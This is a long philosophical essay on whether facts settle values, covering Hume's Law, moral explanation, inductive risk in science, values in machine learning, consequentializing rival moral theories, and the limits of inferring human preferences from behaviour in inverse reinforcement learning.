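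She then proves that factual premises never entail a normative conclusion unless their truth guarantees the conclusion wherever the marks go. Suppose the premises are true and some way of moving the marks makes the conclusion false. Because the premises are factual, they stay true when the marks are moved that way. The argument then has true premises and a false conclusion, so it is not valid.

Prior's first argument falls under the exception because, if tea-drinking is common in England, the either-or sentence is true whatever anyone ought to do. His second argument uses the either-or sentence as a premise, and that premise isn't purely factual, because its truth depends on the marks when tea-drinking is not common.

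A more interesting exception comes from the principle that "ought" implies "can". Many philosophers think that nobody ought to do the impossible, and in 1964 George Mavrodes pointed out that this lets us derive a normative conclusion from a factual premise. If the cook can't save the lobster, it is not the case that the cook ought to save it. In Russell's picture, no possible world contains a saved lobster, so moving the marks could never create an obligation to save it.

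Peter Vranas (2010) argues in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* that Hume's Law is false, because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". He was discussing an earlier version of the theorem. Russell's newer version allows this inference, since anything that happens in every possible world happens in every ideal one, though an obligation to do what would happen anyway gives people little guidance.

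Russell argues that saving a law by adding an "unless" isn't cheating, because the other principles need the same exception. If perpetual motion machines are impossible, for example, nobody will ever build one, so a premise that isn't about any particular time leads to a conclusion about the future.

Pigden points out that the theorem doesn't support the view that moral claims can't be true or false, though people sometimes take the is–ought gap to show this. We can't deduce tomorrow's events from yesterday's either, and few people conclude that there are no facts about tomorrow. The theorem is also compatible with the popular view that the moral facts depend entirely on the non-moral ones. If causing pointless pain makes an act wrong, the connection may be necessary even though logic alone doesn't reveal it.

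The comparison with other principles also shows that the gap excludes little. A thousand green emeralds don't entail that all emeralds are green, but they still seem to be good evidence for it. *in defense of the gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that people who believe in moral facts will have to argue for them by abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for something. Scientists argue for electrons this way. Whether the method also works for moral facts depends on whether they explain anything.

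### Whether moral facts explain anything

Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that facts don't settle values. In his example, you turn a corner, see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and see at once that this is wrong. He compares you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." We would normally explain the physicist's thought by mentioning the proton, which caused the trail. But we need only mention the burning cat and your moral outlook to explain why you thought the children were doing wrong. We would expect you to think so even if wrongness didn't exist.

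If Harman is right, your reaction to an act is evidence about your upbringing and psychology but not about right and wrong. In Bayesian terms, the reaction is equally likely whether or not the act is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that we use moral facts in explanations all the time. For example, we think Hitler did what he did partly because he was morally depraved. We can test this by asking whether he would have done the same things if he had not been depraved, and surely he would not have. Similarly, if the children had been doing nothing wrong, perhaps just washing the cat, we would not have thought they were doing something wrong.

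This test seems too easy to pass. To imagine Hitler without his depravity, we have to imagine him with different beliefs and desires, and those differences would explain his better behaviour whether or not we called them moral. Sturgeon's defenders can point out that biology has the same relation to physics. We can't change an animal's genes without changing its atoms, but nobody concludes that genes explain nothing. The comparison is fair, though biologists can usually agree on which arrangements of atoms are genes.

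Sturgeon also noticed that Harman lets the physicist assume a theory of protons, without which the trail would not be evidence for a proton. If the physicist may use background theory, the person watching the children should be allowed to use background moral theory, such as that it is wrong to cause pain for fun. This is Duhem's point that nobody tests a hypothesis in isolation, and Sturgeon seems right to apply it here. But it does little to help people agree, since someone with a different moral theory will draw different conclusions from watching the same children burn the cat.

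Peter Railton tried to define moral facts in a way that would let us study them. He began with what is good for a single person, which he took to be what that person would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and rational. In his example, a traveller, Lonnie, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will be hard to digest. If he knew, he would want himself to drink clear fluids instead. If he happens to drink some and feels better, he may start to want them, and the fact that they were good for him helps explain why.

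Railton then treated morality as what would be rational if everybody's interests counted equally. He suggested that a society that ignores some group's interests tends to suffer discontent, which creates pressure for change. On this account, injustice can help explain a revolt, and historians can check whether it does.

Richard Boyd similarly compared goodness with health. Friendship, cooperation and other things that satisfy human needs tend to support one another, and he thought that "good" refers to this cluster, whose exact contents we discover by experience. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a story about a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose what people on Earth call "right" has always tracked what makes everyone happier, and what people on the other planet call "right" has always tracked obedience to certain rules. On Boyd's theory, the two populations would be using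 the same word for different things. Yet if they discussed whether to tell a lie that would make everyone happier, they would seem to disagree.

Moral naturalists such as Boyd and Railton think moral facts are part of the natural world that science studies. They are probably right that evidence can show whether neglecting people's interests leads to unrest. But an aristocrat could accept all this evidence and conclude that he needs more police. Persuading him that his society is unjust in a sense that should bother him would require persuading him that everyone's interests count equally, which Railton's account assumes from the start.

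### Cruelty and promises

Other philosophers have looked for statements that are both factual and normative. John Searle gave a famous example in 1964. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." Searle infers, in order, that Jones has promised to pay, has placed himself under an obligation, is under an obligation, and ought to pay. Each step seems to follow from what the words mean. The usual reply is that someone can use the word "obligation" to describe the rules of promising without endorsing them. An anthropologist can report that a man's honour code obliges him to fight a duel without thinking that the man ought to fight.

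Hilary Putnam argued that many ordinary concepts mix description and evaluation so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. His favourite example was "cruel". A historian who writes that a king was cruel criticises the king, but she can also write that his cruelty provoked rebellions, which is a factual claim. R. M. Hare answered such examples by dividing the word into a neutral description, such as "deliberately causes great suffering", and an attitude of disapproval. Putnam replied that the neutral description picks out the wrong cases. Before anaesthetics, surgeons deliberately caused terrible pain without being cruel, and a person can be very cruel without causing obvious pain. Putnam thought you can't tell which new cases count as cruel unless you understand what people who use the word care about.

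If Putnam is right, two people who describe what they saw as "a cruel prank" share some values as well as some evidence. But people can reject a concept entirely. Someone can learn exactly which films a church calls blasphemous and still think there is nothing wrong with them. No observation would prevent someone from taking the same attitude to cruelty, although it is much harder to sympathise with a person who does. And people who share the concept of cruelty can still disagree about whether boiling a lobster is cruel.

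### What evidence can settle despite the gap

Max Weber thought science could show which means would achieve a given goal and what other effects they would have, but not which goals to pursue. Charles Manski makes a similar division for economic policy in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). He says values determine what counts as social welfare, the environment determines what we can do, and science determines how much we know about the consequences.

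Evidence can settle much of what people argue about. If two people both want to reduce poverty but disagree about whether to do it with a higher minimum wage or a tax credit, they need better estimates rather than a moral theory. Evidence can show that a plan is impossible, in which case nobody ought to carry it out. It can also show that one policy does better than another by everybody's standards. If a tax credit lifted more people out of poverty than a higher minimum wage, eliminated fewer jobs and had no other drawback, anyone who cared about poverty and jobs would prefer it, however they weighed the two.

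Evidence can also refute the factual premises of moral arguments. If someone says that boiling lobsters is fine because they can't feel anything, biologists might be able to show that they can. This wouldn't prove that boiling them is wrong, since the person might then say that lobsters don't matter even if they suffer. But many people would change their minds. This is why Richard Brandt spent so long asking his Hopi informants what they believed about birds: he wanted to know whether their moral views about birds depended on factual beliefs.

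Facts are necessary but not enough to settle the trade-offs in most decisions. Manski gives the example of a patient at risk of an illness, who can have aggressive treatment now or wait under surveillance. Trials can measure how often each option prevents the illness and how often the treatment has side effects, but the patient still has to decide how bad the side effects are compared with the illness. Economists face the same problem when they rank policies. Manski observes that they often choose a measure of welfare by combining guesses about what society values, surveys of what people want and a concern for manageable mathematics.

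### Values in the choice of theories

Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria that scientists use to choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He said they work as values, which influence a choice, rather than as rules, which determine it. Scientists who share all five can disagree about what each one requires and which matters most.

Kuhn's example was astronomy in the time of Copernicus. Putting the sun at the centre did not at first make predictions more accurate than Ptolemy's. It was simpler in one way, because it explained the backward loops of the planets without adding a special mechanism for each, but the calculations were about as laborious as before. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, which explained the fall of stones as movement towards the centre of the universe. Two good astronomers could therefore have chosen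 different systems. Kuhn thought this was healthy, because if every scientist followed the same rule, either they would all abandon an old theory at once or none would ever risk working on a new one.

Epistemic values, which are supposed to help scientists find the truth, don't look like moral or political ones. The ideal of value-free science, in its usual modern form, accepts that scientists must use epistemic values but asks them to keep social and moral values out of their reasoning. Helen Longino argues that scientists can't keep the two kinds of values apart, and that social values help fill the gap between evidence and theory.

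One of Longino's cases concerns human evolution. Some anthropologists took chipped stones as evidence that men's hunting drove the development of tools and intelligence. Others thought that women had invented the first tools to gather plants, and that these were made of materials such as wood and reed, which had rotted away. We can't tell from the stones who made them or what for, and Longino thought that both sides relied partly on assumptions about men and women.

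Longino also questions Kuhn's criteria themselves. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Tom Sterkenburg describes how she compares two criteria, consistency with accepted theories and novelty. If the accepted theories ignore women, insisting on consistency with them helps keep women out of new theories too, so Longino concludes that consistency is no more politically neutral than novelty. Sterkenburg also reports an example from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in which trials of a sleeping drug did not consider that men and women process drugs differently, and many women took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as typical made things simpler, but Johnson thinks this kind of simplicity carried a social bias.

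Longino argues convincingly that political values influence which theories people think of and which evidence they collect, but those values don't make a theory more likely to be true. Wanting less sexist science was a good reason to look for alternatives to the hunting story, and the alternatives still needed evidence. The sleeping drug is an even clearer example, because researchers could discover the error by measuring how women responded to it.

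### How sure a scientist needs to be

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives a different argument, which doesn't depend on blurring the line between epistemic and moral values. Rudner starts from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner says that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles was sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an unstoppable chain reaction, and why they thought that this was sure enough.

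Rudner gives no formula, but we can derive one. Let p be the probability of hypothesis H given the evidence, L₁ the loss from accepting H if it is false, and L₂ the loss from rejecting H if it is true. Count the loss from a correct decision as zero. Then:

expected loss from accepting H = (1 − p) × L₁

expected loss from rejecting H = p × L₂

Accepting H has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × L₁ is less than p × L₂, which is the same as

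p > L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

Suppose that p is 0.9. If wrongly accepting H would be 5 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83, and we should accept H. If it would be 20 times as bad, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95, and we should not. Two scientists can therefore share all their evidence, agree that H is 90% likely, and reasonably disagree about whether to accept it. The two jurors in the discussion of Uniqueness disagreed in a similar way, but they differed only in how much they minded having a false belief, whereas the losses here include deaths and wasted money.

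Carl Hempel later called the chance of making such a mistake "inductive risk". In the argument from inductive risk, the losses from a mistake affect the threshold for accepting a hypothesis but not p, the probability that it is true. The argument therefore does not imply that wanting a hypothesis to be true makes it more likely.

### Whether scientists can just report probabilities

The obvious reply to Rudner is that scientists should tell us the probability and let us decide what to do. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used Rudner's own argument to support this view. Suppose it is 99% likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus, and that a doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. If a mistake with the monkeys is 20 times as bad as throwing away good vaccine, the vet should use it. If a mistake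 with the children is 1,000 times as bad, the doctor should not, because the probability would have to be about 99.9% to justify the risk.

A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis will therefore serve either the doctor or the vet badly. The problem is worse for a law of physics, which people may use for thousands of purposes the scientist has never heard of. Jeffrey concluded that accepting hypotheses is not the scientist's job. If scientists report that a hypothesis is 99% probable, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own values.

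Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that to report a probability of 99% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and the scientist must also decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. His answer is consistent, since a person can be 99% confident of something without accepting a claim about their confidence. But Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it doesn't look much like ordinary science, in which textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

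The need for such a theory seems the more serious problem, because the reported number depends on a prior. If the doctor and the scientist started with different priors, the scientist's 99% may not be right for the doctor. The scientist could report the likelihood ratio instead, but that often depends on assumptions about how the experiment worked.

Scientists who advise governments may also be unable to report everything they think. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientific advisers because of the form in which they have to report their results. If a government asks whether a flood is "likely" or "very likely" and an adviser's opinion falls on the border, the adviser has to choose, and would naturally consider which mistake would do more harm.

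### The rat livers

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas gives a better reason to doubt that value judgments can be left until scientists have finished. Scientists take inductive risks long before they reach a probability, for instance when they choose a statistical test or decide how to classify what they see. People who later use the results usually never hear about these choices.

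Her main example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study, especially on its slides of the female rats' livers. A pathologist re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations found different numbers of tumours. Even with a new classification system, the seven pathologists could not always agree, so they settled disputed cases by majority vote.

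A pathologist who calls every borderline case harmless will rarely report a tumour that isn't there but will probably miss some real ones, which risks weak regulation and harm to public health. One who calls every borderline case cancerous will rarely miss a real tumour but will probably report some that aren't there, which risks expensive, unnecessary regulation. After the 1990 evaluation, Maine relaxed its rules.

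Researchers often avoid this kind of problem by not telling the pathologists which animals received the chemical. Douglas supports the practice but says it could not fully work here, because livers from the two higher-dose groups also showed visible signs of poisoning. Most of the borderline cases came from those groups, so the pathologists could foresee the consequences of each kind of mistake.

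Choosing a standard of statistical significance raises the same issue. Under the common 5% standard, a harmless chemical has a 1 in 20 chance of looking harmful. A 1% standard cuts this to 1 in 100 but misses more real effects. If a chemical's true effect is twice the standard error of the measurement, a one-sided test misses it about 36% of the time at the 5% standard and 63% of the time at the 1% standard. A larger study would reduce both kinds of mistake, but Douglas cites an estimate that a two-year study of just 200 rats costs about $3 million.

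Even a perfect reading of the slides would not have settled whether the study had revealed a safe dose of dioxin, which toxicologists disagreed about. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats given none, but the study had only about 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, that would average half an extra case among 50 rats, which is too few to detect.

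Douglas thinks values help scientists decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, a role she calls indirect. She does not think scientists may believe whatever suits their politics, and she agrees with Hempel that values have no bearing on whether a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis, given a set of background assumptions. The pathologists could reply by putting borderline cases in a separate category and publishing every slide. This would help people with different values use the same data, and it seems clearly better than a hidden vote, but the pathologists would still have to decide which cases were borderline.

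### Whether learning algorithms can be value-free

Johnson has extended these arguments to machine learning, in which a computer program uses patterns in examples to make predictions about new cases. She argues that a learning algorithm could not be free of values even if its data and its designers had no social biases. Her argument, as Sterkenburg sets it out, starts from underdetermination. Like anyone choosing between "green" and "grue", an algorithm needs assumptions that its data can't supply, such as a preference for simple patterns. Johnson then uses Longino's argument that epistemic and social reasons for choosing such assumptions can't be clearly separated.

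She also uses the argument from inductive risk. Engineers might accept a fairly unreliable program for recognising people if it only turned on the office lights, but they would want a much more reliable one in a self-driving car.

Sterkenburg thinks the argument from underdetermination reaches its conclusion too quickly. Algorithms do need assumptions, but designers can have epistemic reasons for choosing them. Statistical learning theory provides an example. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 possible rules for classifying images on 10,000 randomly chosen images. A standard calculation shows that, with 95% confidence, every rule's error rate on those images is within about 2.3 percentage points of its error rate on new images from the same source. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ rules, the same calculation gives a margin of 59 points, which is too wide to be useful. So the engineer has a nonpolitical reason to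 choose from a limited set of rules, and that reason doesn't assume that the true pattern is simple.

Sterkenburg also borrows the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between the reasons that move people and the reasons that justify what they do. Discovering what moved someone doesn't refute the justification. A politician who owns a nursing home might vote for better healthcare for the elderly because it will make him rich, even though there are also good public reasons for the vote. An engineer might choose a simple algorithm because it needs little computing power, even though the choice also has a sound epistemic justification.

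He doesn't conclude that learning algorithms are value-free, because he accepts that engineers inevitably make other value judgments when they put the epistemic principles into practice. He and Johnson disagree mainly about whether underdetermination is enough to prove that values are involved, and he seems to be right that it isn't. But values still come in when an engineer chooses between programs. One program might be right 95% of the time overall, with 99% accuracy for four-fifths of the population and 79% for everyone else. Another might be right 94% of the time for both groups. The test results show exactly how the two programs differ, and an engineer who picks the one with the higher average has decided to count every error equally, whoever suffers from it.

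### Making decisions without choosing a theory

Manski doubts that researchers need to choose one theory when several fit the data. They often pick the simplest, but he says he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He especially criticizes policy analysts who make exact predictions from assumptions they can't support. Two groups can do this with different assumptions and then contradict each other with complete confidence, which he calls "dueling certitudes".

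His alternative, partial identification, is to work out the whole range of answers that the data allow under assumptions that are easy to defend. Suppose 100 patients try a new treatment. Forty recover, 30 do not, and researchers lose contact with the other 30. If we assume that the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the rest, the recovery rate is 57%. If we assume nothing about them, it is between 40% and 70%. A larger trial with the same proportion of missing patients would not narrow this range.

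Manski argues that weak assumptions make wide agreement possible. Here, people who would quarrel about the 57% can all accept the range from 40% to 70%. But a range may not be enough for them to decide what to do. Suppose we know that the old treatment cures 50% of patients. Somebody who wants to guard against the worst result will keep the old treatment, because the new one might cure only 40%. Jeffrey criticised a closely related rule for treating nature as an opponent who knows what we want and tries to stop us getting it.

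Another person may want to limit how far she could fall short of the better treatment's cure rate. If she keeps the old treatment and the new one would have cured 70%, she falls short by 20 percentage points. If she switches and the new one cures only 40%, she falls short by 10. She therefore chooses the new treatment. These two people have the same data and make the same assumptions, and both want to cure as many patients as possible. They choose different treatments because they disagree about how to act when they don't know the odds.

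## Different values that fit the same judgments and behaviour

Anyone who saw only which treatment each of those two people chose might wrongly conclude that they valued different things. This mistake is easy to make because we have to infer values from what people say and do.

Hume's complaint was about writers who start from plain facts. Suppose a reasoner also has moral data: all the judgments people have made about right and wrong, all their choices, and everything they have written about ethics. There are reasons to doubt that even these data would settle what people value.

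### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually test moral theories against considered judgments, which are moral judgments people make under good conditions. John Rawls, who made this method famous, left out judgments people make when they are upset or frightened, or stand to gain from the answer. On his account, you compare the remaining judgments with general principles, and when the two conflict, you change whichever you are less sure of. You reach reflective equilibrium when your principles and judgments fit together and you no longer want to change either.

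Suppose Priya believes we should always save as many lives as we can, but also thinks a surgeon must not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. She can't keep both beliefs, and she will probably change the principle. But if she thinks boiling lobsters alive is fine and then learns that they suffer, her principle against causing needless pain may lead her to change her mind.

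Nelson Goodman had already described the same method for logic. We change a rule if it leads to inferences we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we don't want to change.

The method does not guarantee that two people will reach the same conclusions. Quentin might be more certain that we should save as many lives as possible than he is of any judgment about surgeons, and so conclude that the surgeon should kill the visitor. Richard Brandt, who did the fieldwork among the Hopi, complained that people who use the method may only be rearranging their prejudices. Norman Daniels answered that they should also consider what they know about psychology and society, which might show that a judgment comes from disgust at an unfamiliar custom. This would help, but they would still have to decide whether disgust is a bad guide to right and wrong.

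### Agreeing about what is wrong but not why

Even if everyone reached the same judgments about particular cases, they might not agree on a moral theory. Baumann (2025), in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, likens considered moral judgments to the observations scientists use to test theories. Two moral theories might fit all of these judgments and still conflict, as Bohm's and Everett's quantum theories fit the same experiments but conflict about what exists.

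Textbooks usually present the main moral theories as differing both on which acts are wrong and on what makes them wrong. Consequentialists think an act is right if it has the best outcome. Kantians think we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Contractualists think we should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Baumann suggests that the theories might turn out to agree on which acts are wrong but still differ on what makes them wrong.

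His problem differs from the ones Hume and Brandt raised. He sets aside whether non-moral facts can settle moral theories and assumes that people already agree about the cases. If he is right, even complete agreement about which acts are wrong would not show why they are wrong.

### Turning a rule into a ranking

Some consequentialists claim that they can match the verdicts of any plausible rival theory. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) starts with the case of killing one person to save five. Deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, say we may not kill the one. Consequentialists seem to have to disagree, since five deaths are worse than one. But they can reply that killing is worse than letting die, so the outcome in which somebody kills is not the best one.

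The philosopher James Dreier called this move "consequentializing" in 1993. He takes whatever a rival theory treats as important about an act and counts it as part of the outcome. If lying is wrong, for example, then the fact that you lied makes the outcome worse. That fact is not an effect of the lie in the ordinary sense, but *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of Baumann's book, points out that philosophers such as G. E. Moore and John Broome had already understood consequences this broadly.

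For example, we can count each death as 1 unit of badness and each killing as 10 more. Ann can save five people from a disease only by killing one healthy man. If she kills him, the badness is 1 + 10 = 11. If she refuses, five people die and the badness is 5. By this count, the outcome is better if she refuses, which is what deontologists say she should do.

The recipe goes wrong if five murderers are about to kill the five people, and Ann can stop them only by killing the man. If she kills him, the badness is still 11. If she refuses, there are five deaths and five killings, so the badness is 55. The recipe therefore seems to imply that she should kill him, although most deontologists would say that she still may not. Making killing worse doesn't help. If each killing adds 1,000 instead of 10, killing the man still has the lower total, at 1,001 compared with 5,005.

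The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking. In Ann's ranking, only killings by Ann add 10. The badness is then 11 if she kills the man and 5 if she refuses, so she should refuse. In Ben's ranking, only killings by Ben add 10, so he should refuse too if he could stop the same murders in the same way. The separate rankings mean that each of them has a special reason not to be the killer, not that refusing is good for either of them.

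Ann's ranking may need more adjustments. Suppose that she poisoned the five people yesterday and can get the antidote only by killing the man today. Her ranking gives 11 if she kills him and 55 if she lets the poison work, so it favours killing him unless it treats what she does now differently from what she did earlier. It would also allow her to kill one person to save twelve from a disease, because 11 is less than 12. To forbid killing no matter how many lives are at stake, the ranking has to make the extra badness of killing infinite.

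Deontologists could also copy a consequentialist's verdicts one by one as a very long list of commandments, though the philosopher Shelly Kagan compared this kind of list to a shopping list. Douglas Portmore suggested a neater way to copy utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible. In his version, a Kantian can say that treating people as ends in themselves just means giving everyone's interests equal weight in producing the most well-being.

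Some theories are too specific to be reinterpreted to match others like this. If an act is right only when it benefits God's chosen people, and we know who they are, no reinterpretation can make it right for them to suffer for everyone else's benefit. Baumann also leaves open whether consequentialists can solve every technical problem, such as how to allow for heroic acts that are good but not required.

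### Parfit's convergence

Derek Parfit argued for a similar kind of agreement without using any such recipe. In *On What Matters*, published in 2011, he claimed that the best versions of Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism support the same principles. His argument went roughly as follows:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everybody to accept. This is Parfit's revision of Kant.
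2. Everyone could rationally choose the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best, and there are no other principles that everyone could rationally choose.
3. So Kantians should accept the principles that would make things go best, which are the principles that rule consequentialists accept.
4. Nobody could reasonably reject these principles, so contractualists should accept them too.

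Parfit compared the three traditions to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) explains that Parfit was defending the view that there are moral truths against the objection that moral disagreement is too deep for there to be any.

The second step is hard to accept without qualification, because if the best principles required you to give up your life to save two strangers, you might have good reason to choose different ones. Parfit thought you could still rationally choose to save the strangers, but many philosophers doubt that this is always so.

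*The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, another chapter of Baumann's book, gives two further limits. First, Parfit compares only three traditions, leaving out virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. Second, the consequentialism he prefers judges rules by their results, whereas the kind that conflicts most sharply with the other traditions judges each act separately. Parfit tried to reduce that conflict too, but only partly succeeded.

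If the three traditions do converge, their agreement may not support the shared principles. In *Looking Back and Ahead*, the book's last chapter, Baumann guesses that decades of objections have pushed rival theories towards the same verdicts. When most philosophers found an implication of a theory monstrous, its defenders changed the theory. Theories adjusted to fit the same verdicts will agree on those verdicts, whether or not any of the theories is right.

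### Whether these rewrites are real alternatives

Robert Nozick called a strategy of this kind "gimmicky" in 1974, and many philosophers have felt the same. Critics made a similar complaint about André Kukla's recipe for producing a rival to any scientific theory. Baumann thinks the moral recipes are more respectable. Many consequentialists believe their theories, whereas Kukla admitted that his were bizarre. Respected philosophers also used the broad idea of consequences and the personal rankings long before anyone wanted to copy every rival theory.

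Paul Hurley objects, more seriously, that if a consequentialist gets the ranking by first asking which acts are wrong, the ranking doesn't explain why they are wrong and is only a "fifth wheel". In the example above, the extra 10 for a killing came from a deontologist's judgment about Ann, and would have been 20 if the judgment had required it.

Baumann replies that this is a fact about how philosophers find the theory, not a fault in the theory. Following Portmore, he says someone could start with rough opinions about which acts are wrong and which outcomes are better, then revise both until they reach reflective equilibrium. They would not have to copy the ranking from a rival theory. This shows that people could discover the ranking in a more honest way, but Hurley could still ask why the ranking makes the act wrong, rather than the act's wrongness determining the ranking.

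Some consequentialists say that the theories differ only in notation, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If so, there is no further question for evidence to settle. Baumann answers that theories with the same verdicts can still give incompatible explanations. A Kantian thinks Ann would do wrong because she would be using the man merely as a means, while a consequentialist thinks she would do wrong because the outcome she brought about would be worse relative to her. It seems natural to call this a real disagreement, but the notational reading becomes much more tempting when consequentialists design their ranking of outcomes to reproduce the Kantian's verdicts and will change it whenever it doesn't.

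More moral data might help us choose between the theories if we count judgments about explanations as well as verdicts. Most people would probably say that if Ann killed the man she would wrong *him*, and this fits the Kantian explanation better. A consequentialist can object that such judgments already assume a theory. Muñoz also suggests that consequentialism is appealing because of an outcome-based view of action, on which killing and letting die do not differ. A consequentialist who makes killing worse can match the deontologist's verdict, but gives up much of the reason to be a consequentialist.

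### Inferring what people want from what they do

Economists infer people's preferences from what they buy. Computer scientists use a similar method called inverse reinforcement learning, in which they represent what someone wants as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number, and try to infer these numbers from the person's behaviour.

The method needs an assumption about how people turn what they want into action. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) call whatever does this a planner, which includes a person's reasoning, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function together produce behaviour, but an observer sees only the behaviour.

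Suppose Dana can either smoke or not smoke each evening, and she always smokes. Here are four explanations:

| How Dana chooses | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rational: does whatever has the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: does whatever has the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Addicted: smokes unless not smoking is better by more than 2 | 0 | 1 |

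All four predict that Dana will smoke, but they give a friend very different reasons for action. The friend might buy her cigarettes if she is rational, but it would be kinder to hide them if she is addicted.

A tax on cigarettes would not show which explanation is right, because Dana would stop smoking at the same point under both. Suppose the tax reduces the reward for smoking by an amount *c*. A rational Dana gets 1 − *c* from smoking and 0 from not smoking, so she will stop when *c* is more than 1. An addicted Dana gets −*c* from smoking and 1 from not smoking, a difference of 1 + *c*. She will stop when this difference is more than 2, which also happens when *c* is more than 1.

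An anti-rational Dana will do the same if she wants to pay tax. We can also change the indifferent explanation so that she smokes when the tax is below 1 and stops when it is above 1, whatever she wants. Each new observation rules out some combinations of planner and reward, but others always remain.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner, meaning the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the behaviour. They assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help.

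Dana could tell us that she wants to quit, but speaking is also behaviour. A rational Dana who loves smoking might say this to please her doctor. We would usually believe her because we assume that people mostly mean what they say, but we don't get that assumption from her behaviour alone.

A mistake could leave Dana much worse off. Suppose the rewards can be anything between −1 and 1, and a friend who doesn't know them decides for her. If the friend always hides the cigarettes or always supplies them, Dana could be 2 units worse off than she might have been. Tossing a coin to decide cuts the worst expected loss to 1 unit, and no other method can guarantee anything better.

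### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation won't exclude the anti-rational one, even though it looks silly. Like Solomonoff, they measure an explanation's complexity by the length of a computer program.

Suppose the shortest program that predicts everything Dana would do is a million bits long. No planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can have a much shorter description, because a few extra instructions would turn the description into a program that predicts her behaviour. But we can easily turn this program into an explanation in which Dana would do all this whatever she wanted. We can also turn it into one in which she is rational, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the program predicts and 0 to everything else.

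These explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. A sensible account of Dana is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. We can reverse both the planner and the rewards in any account by adding two minus signs. So if Dana is mostly rational and loves her children, there is an almost equally simple account in which she hates them and is terrible at getting what she wants.

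This part of the argument is less certain than the one-line proof. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible account is the shortest. They therefore have to assume a reasonable language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Still, they are probably right that simplicity is a better guide to what Dana will do than to which of her actions she would regret.

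They describe their result as a version of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is a little loose, since what Dana wants is a fact about her, and someone could know it without thinking that she ought to have what she wants. But to identify which of her choices were mistakes, we seem to need a standard for how she ought to choose.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that people can know what others want. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like. A computer could use the same assumptions, though it could not get them from behaviour alone. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly argued that we can understand other people only if we assume that most of what they believe is true and reasonable.

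Models of how people think can narrow the choice further. Owain Evans and colleagues infer preferences and biases together, but consider only certain biases, such as caring too much about the immediate future. A smoker named Dana might throw her cigarettes away every morning and buy more every evening. A program that can model people only as perfectly consistent or as having this bias will classify her as biased, which treats buying the cigarettes as the mistake. Most of us would agree, but if she did the same with novels, we might wonder whether throwing them away was the mistake.

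Evidence from inside the brain could help too. If Dana has one system that predicts how much she will enjoy a cigarette and another that makes her crave it, scientists might learn to tell enjoyment from craving. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is only about behaviour. But scientists would still have to decide which system is the better guide to what she values.

A better understanding of the brain may also make the anti-rational explanation less troubling. If "reward" is only a name for the number a planner uses, then reversing both the number and the planner may just be a change of notation. The two explanations conflict only if a higher reward means something more, as it usually does when we ask what people value. It might mean, for example, that Dana wants the result or would be better off with it.

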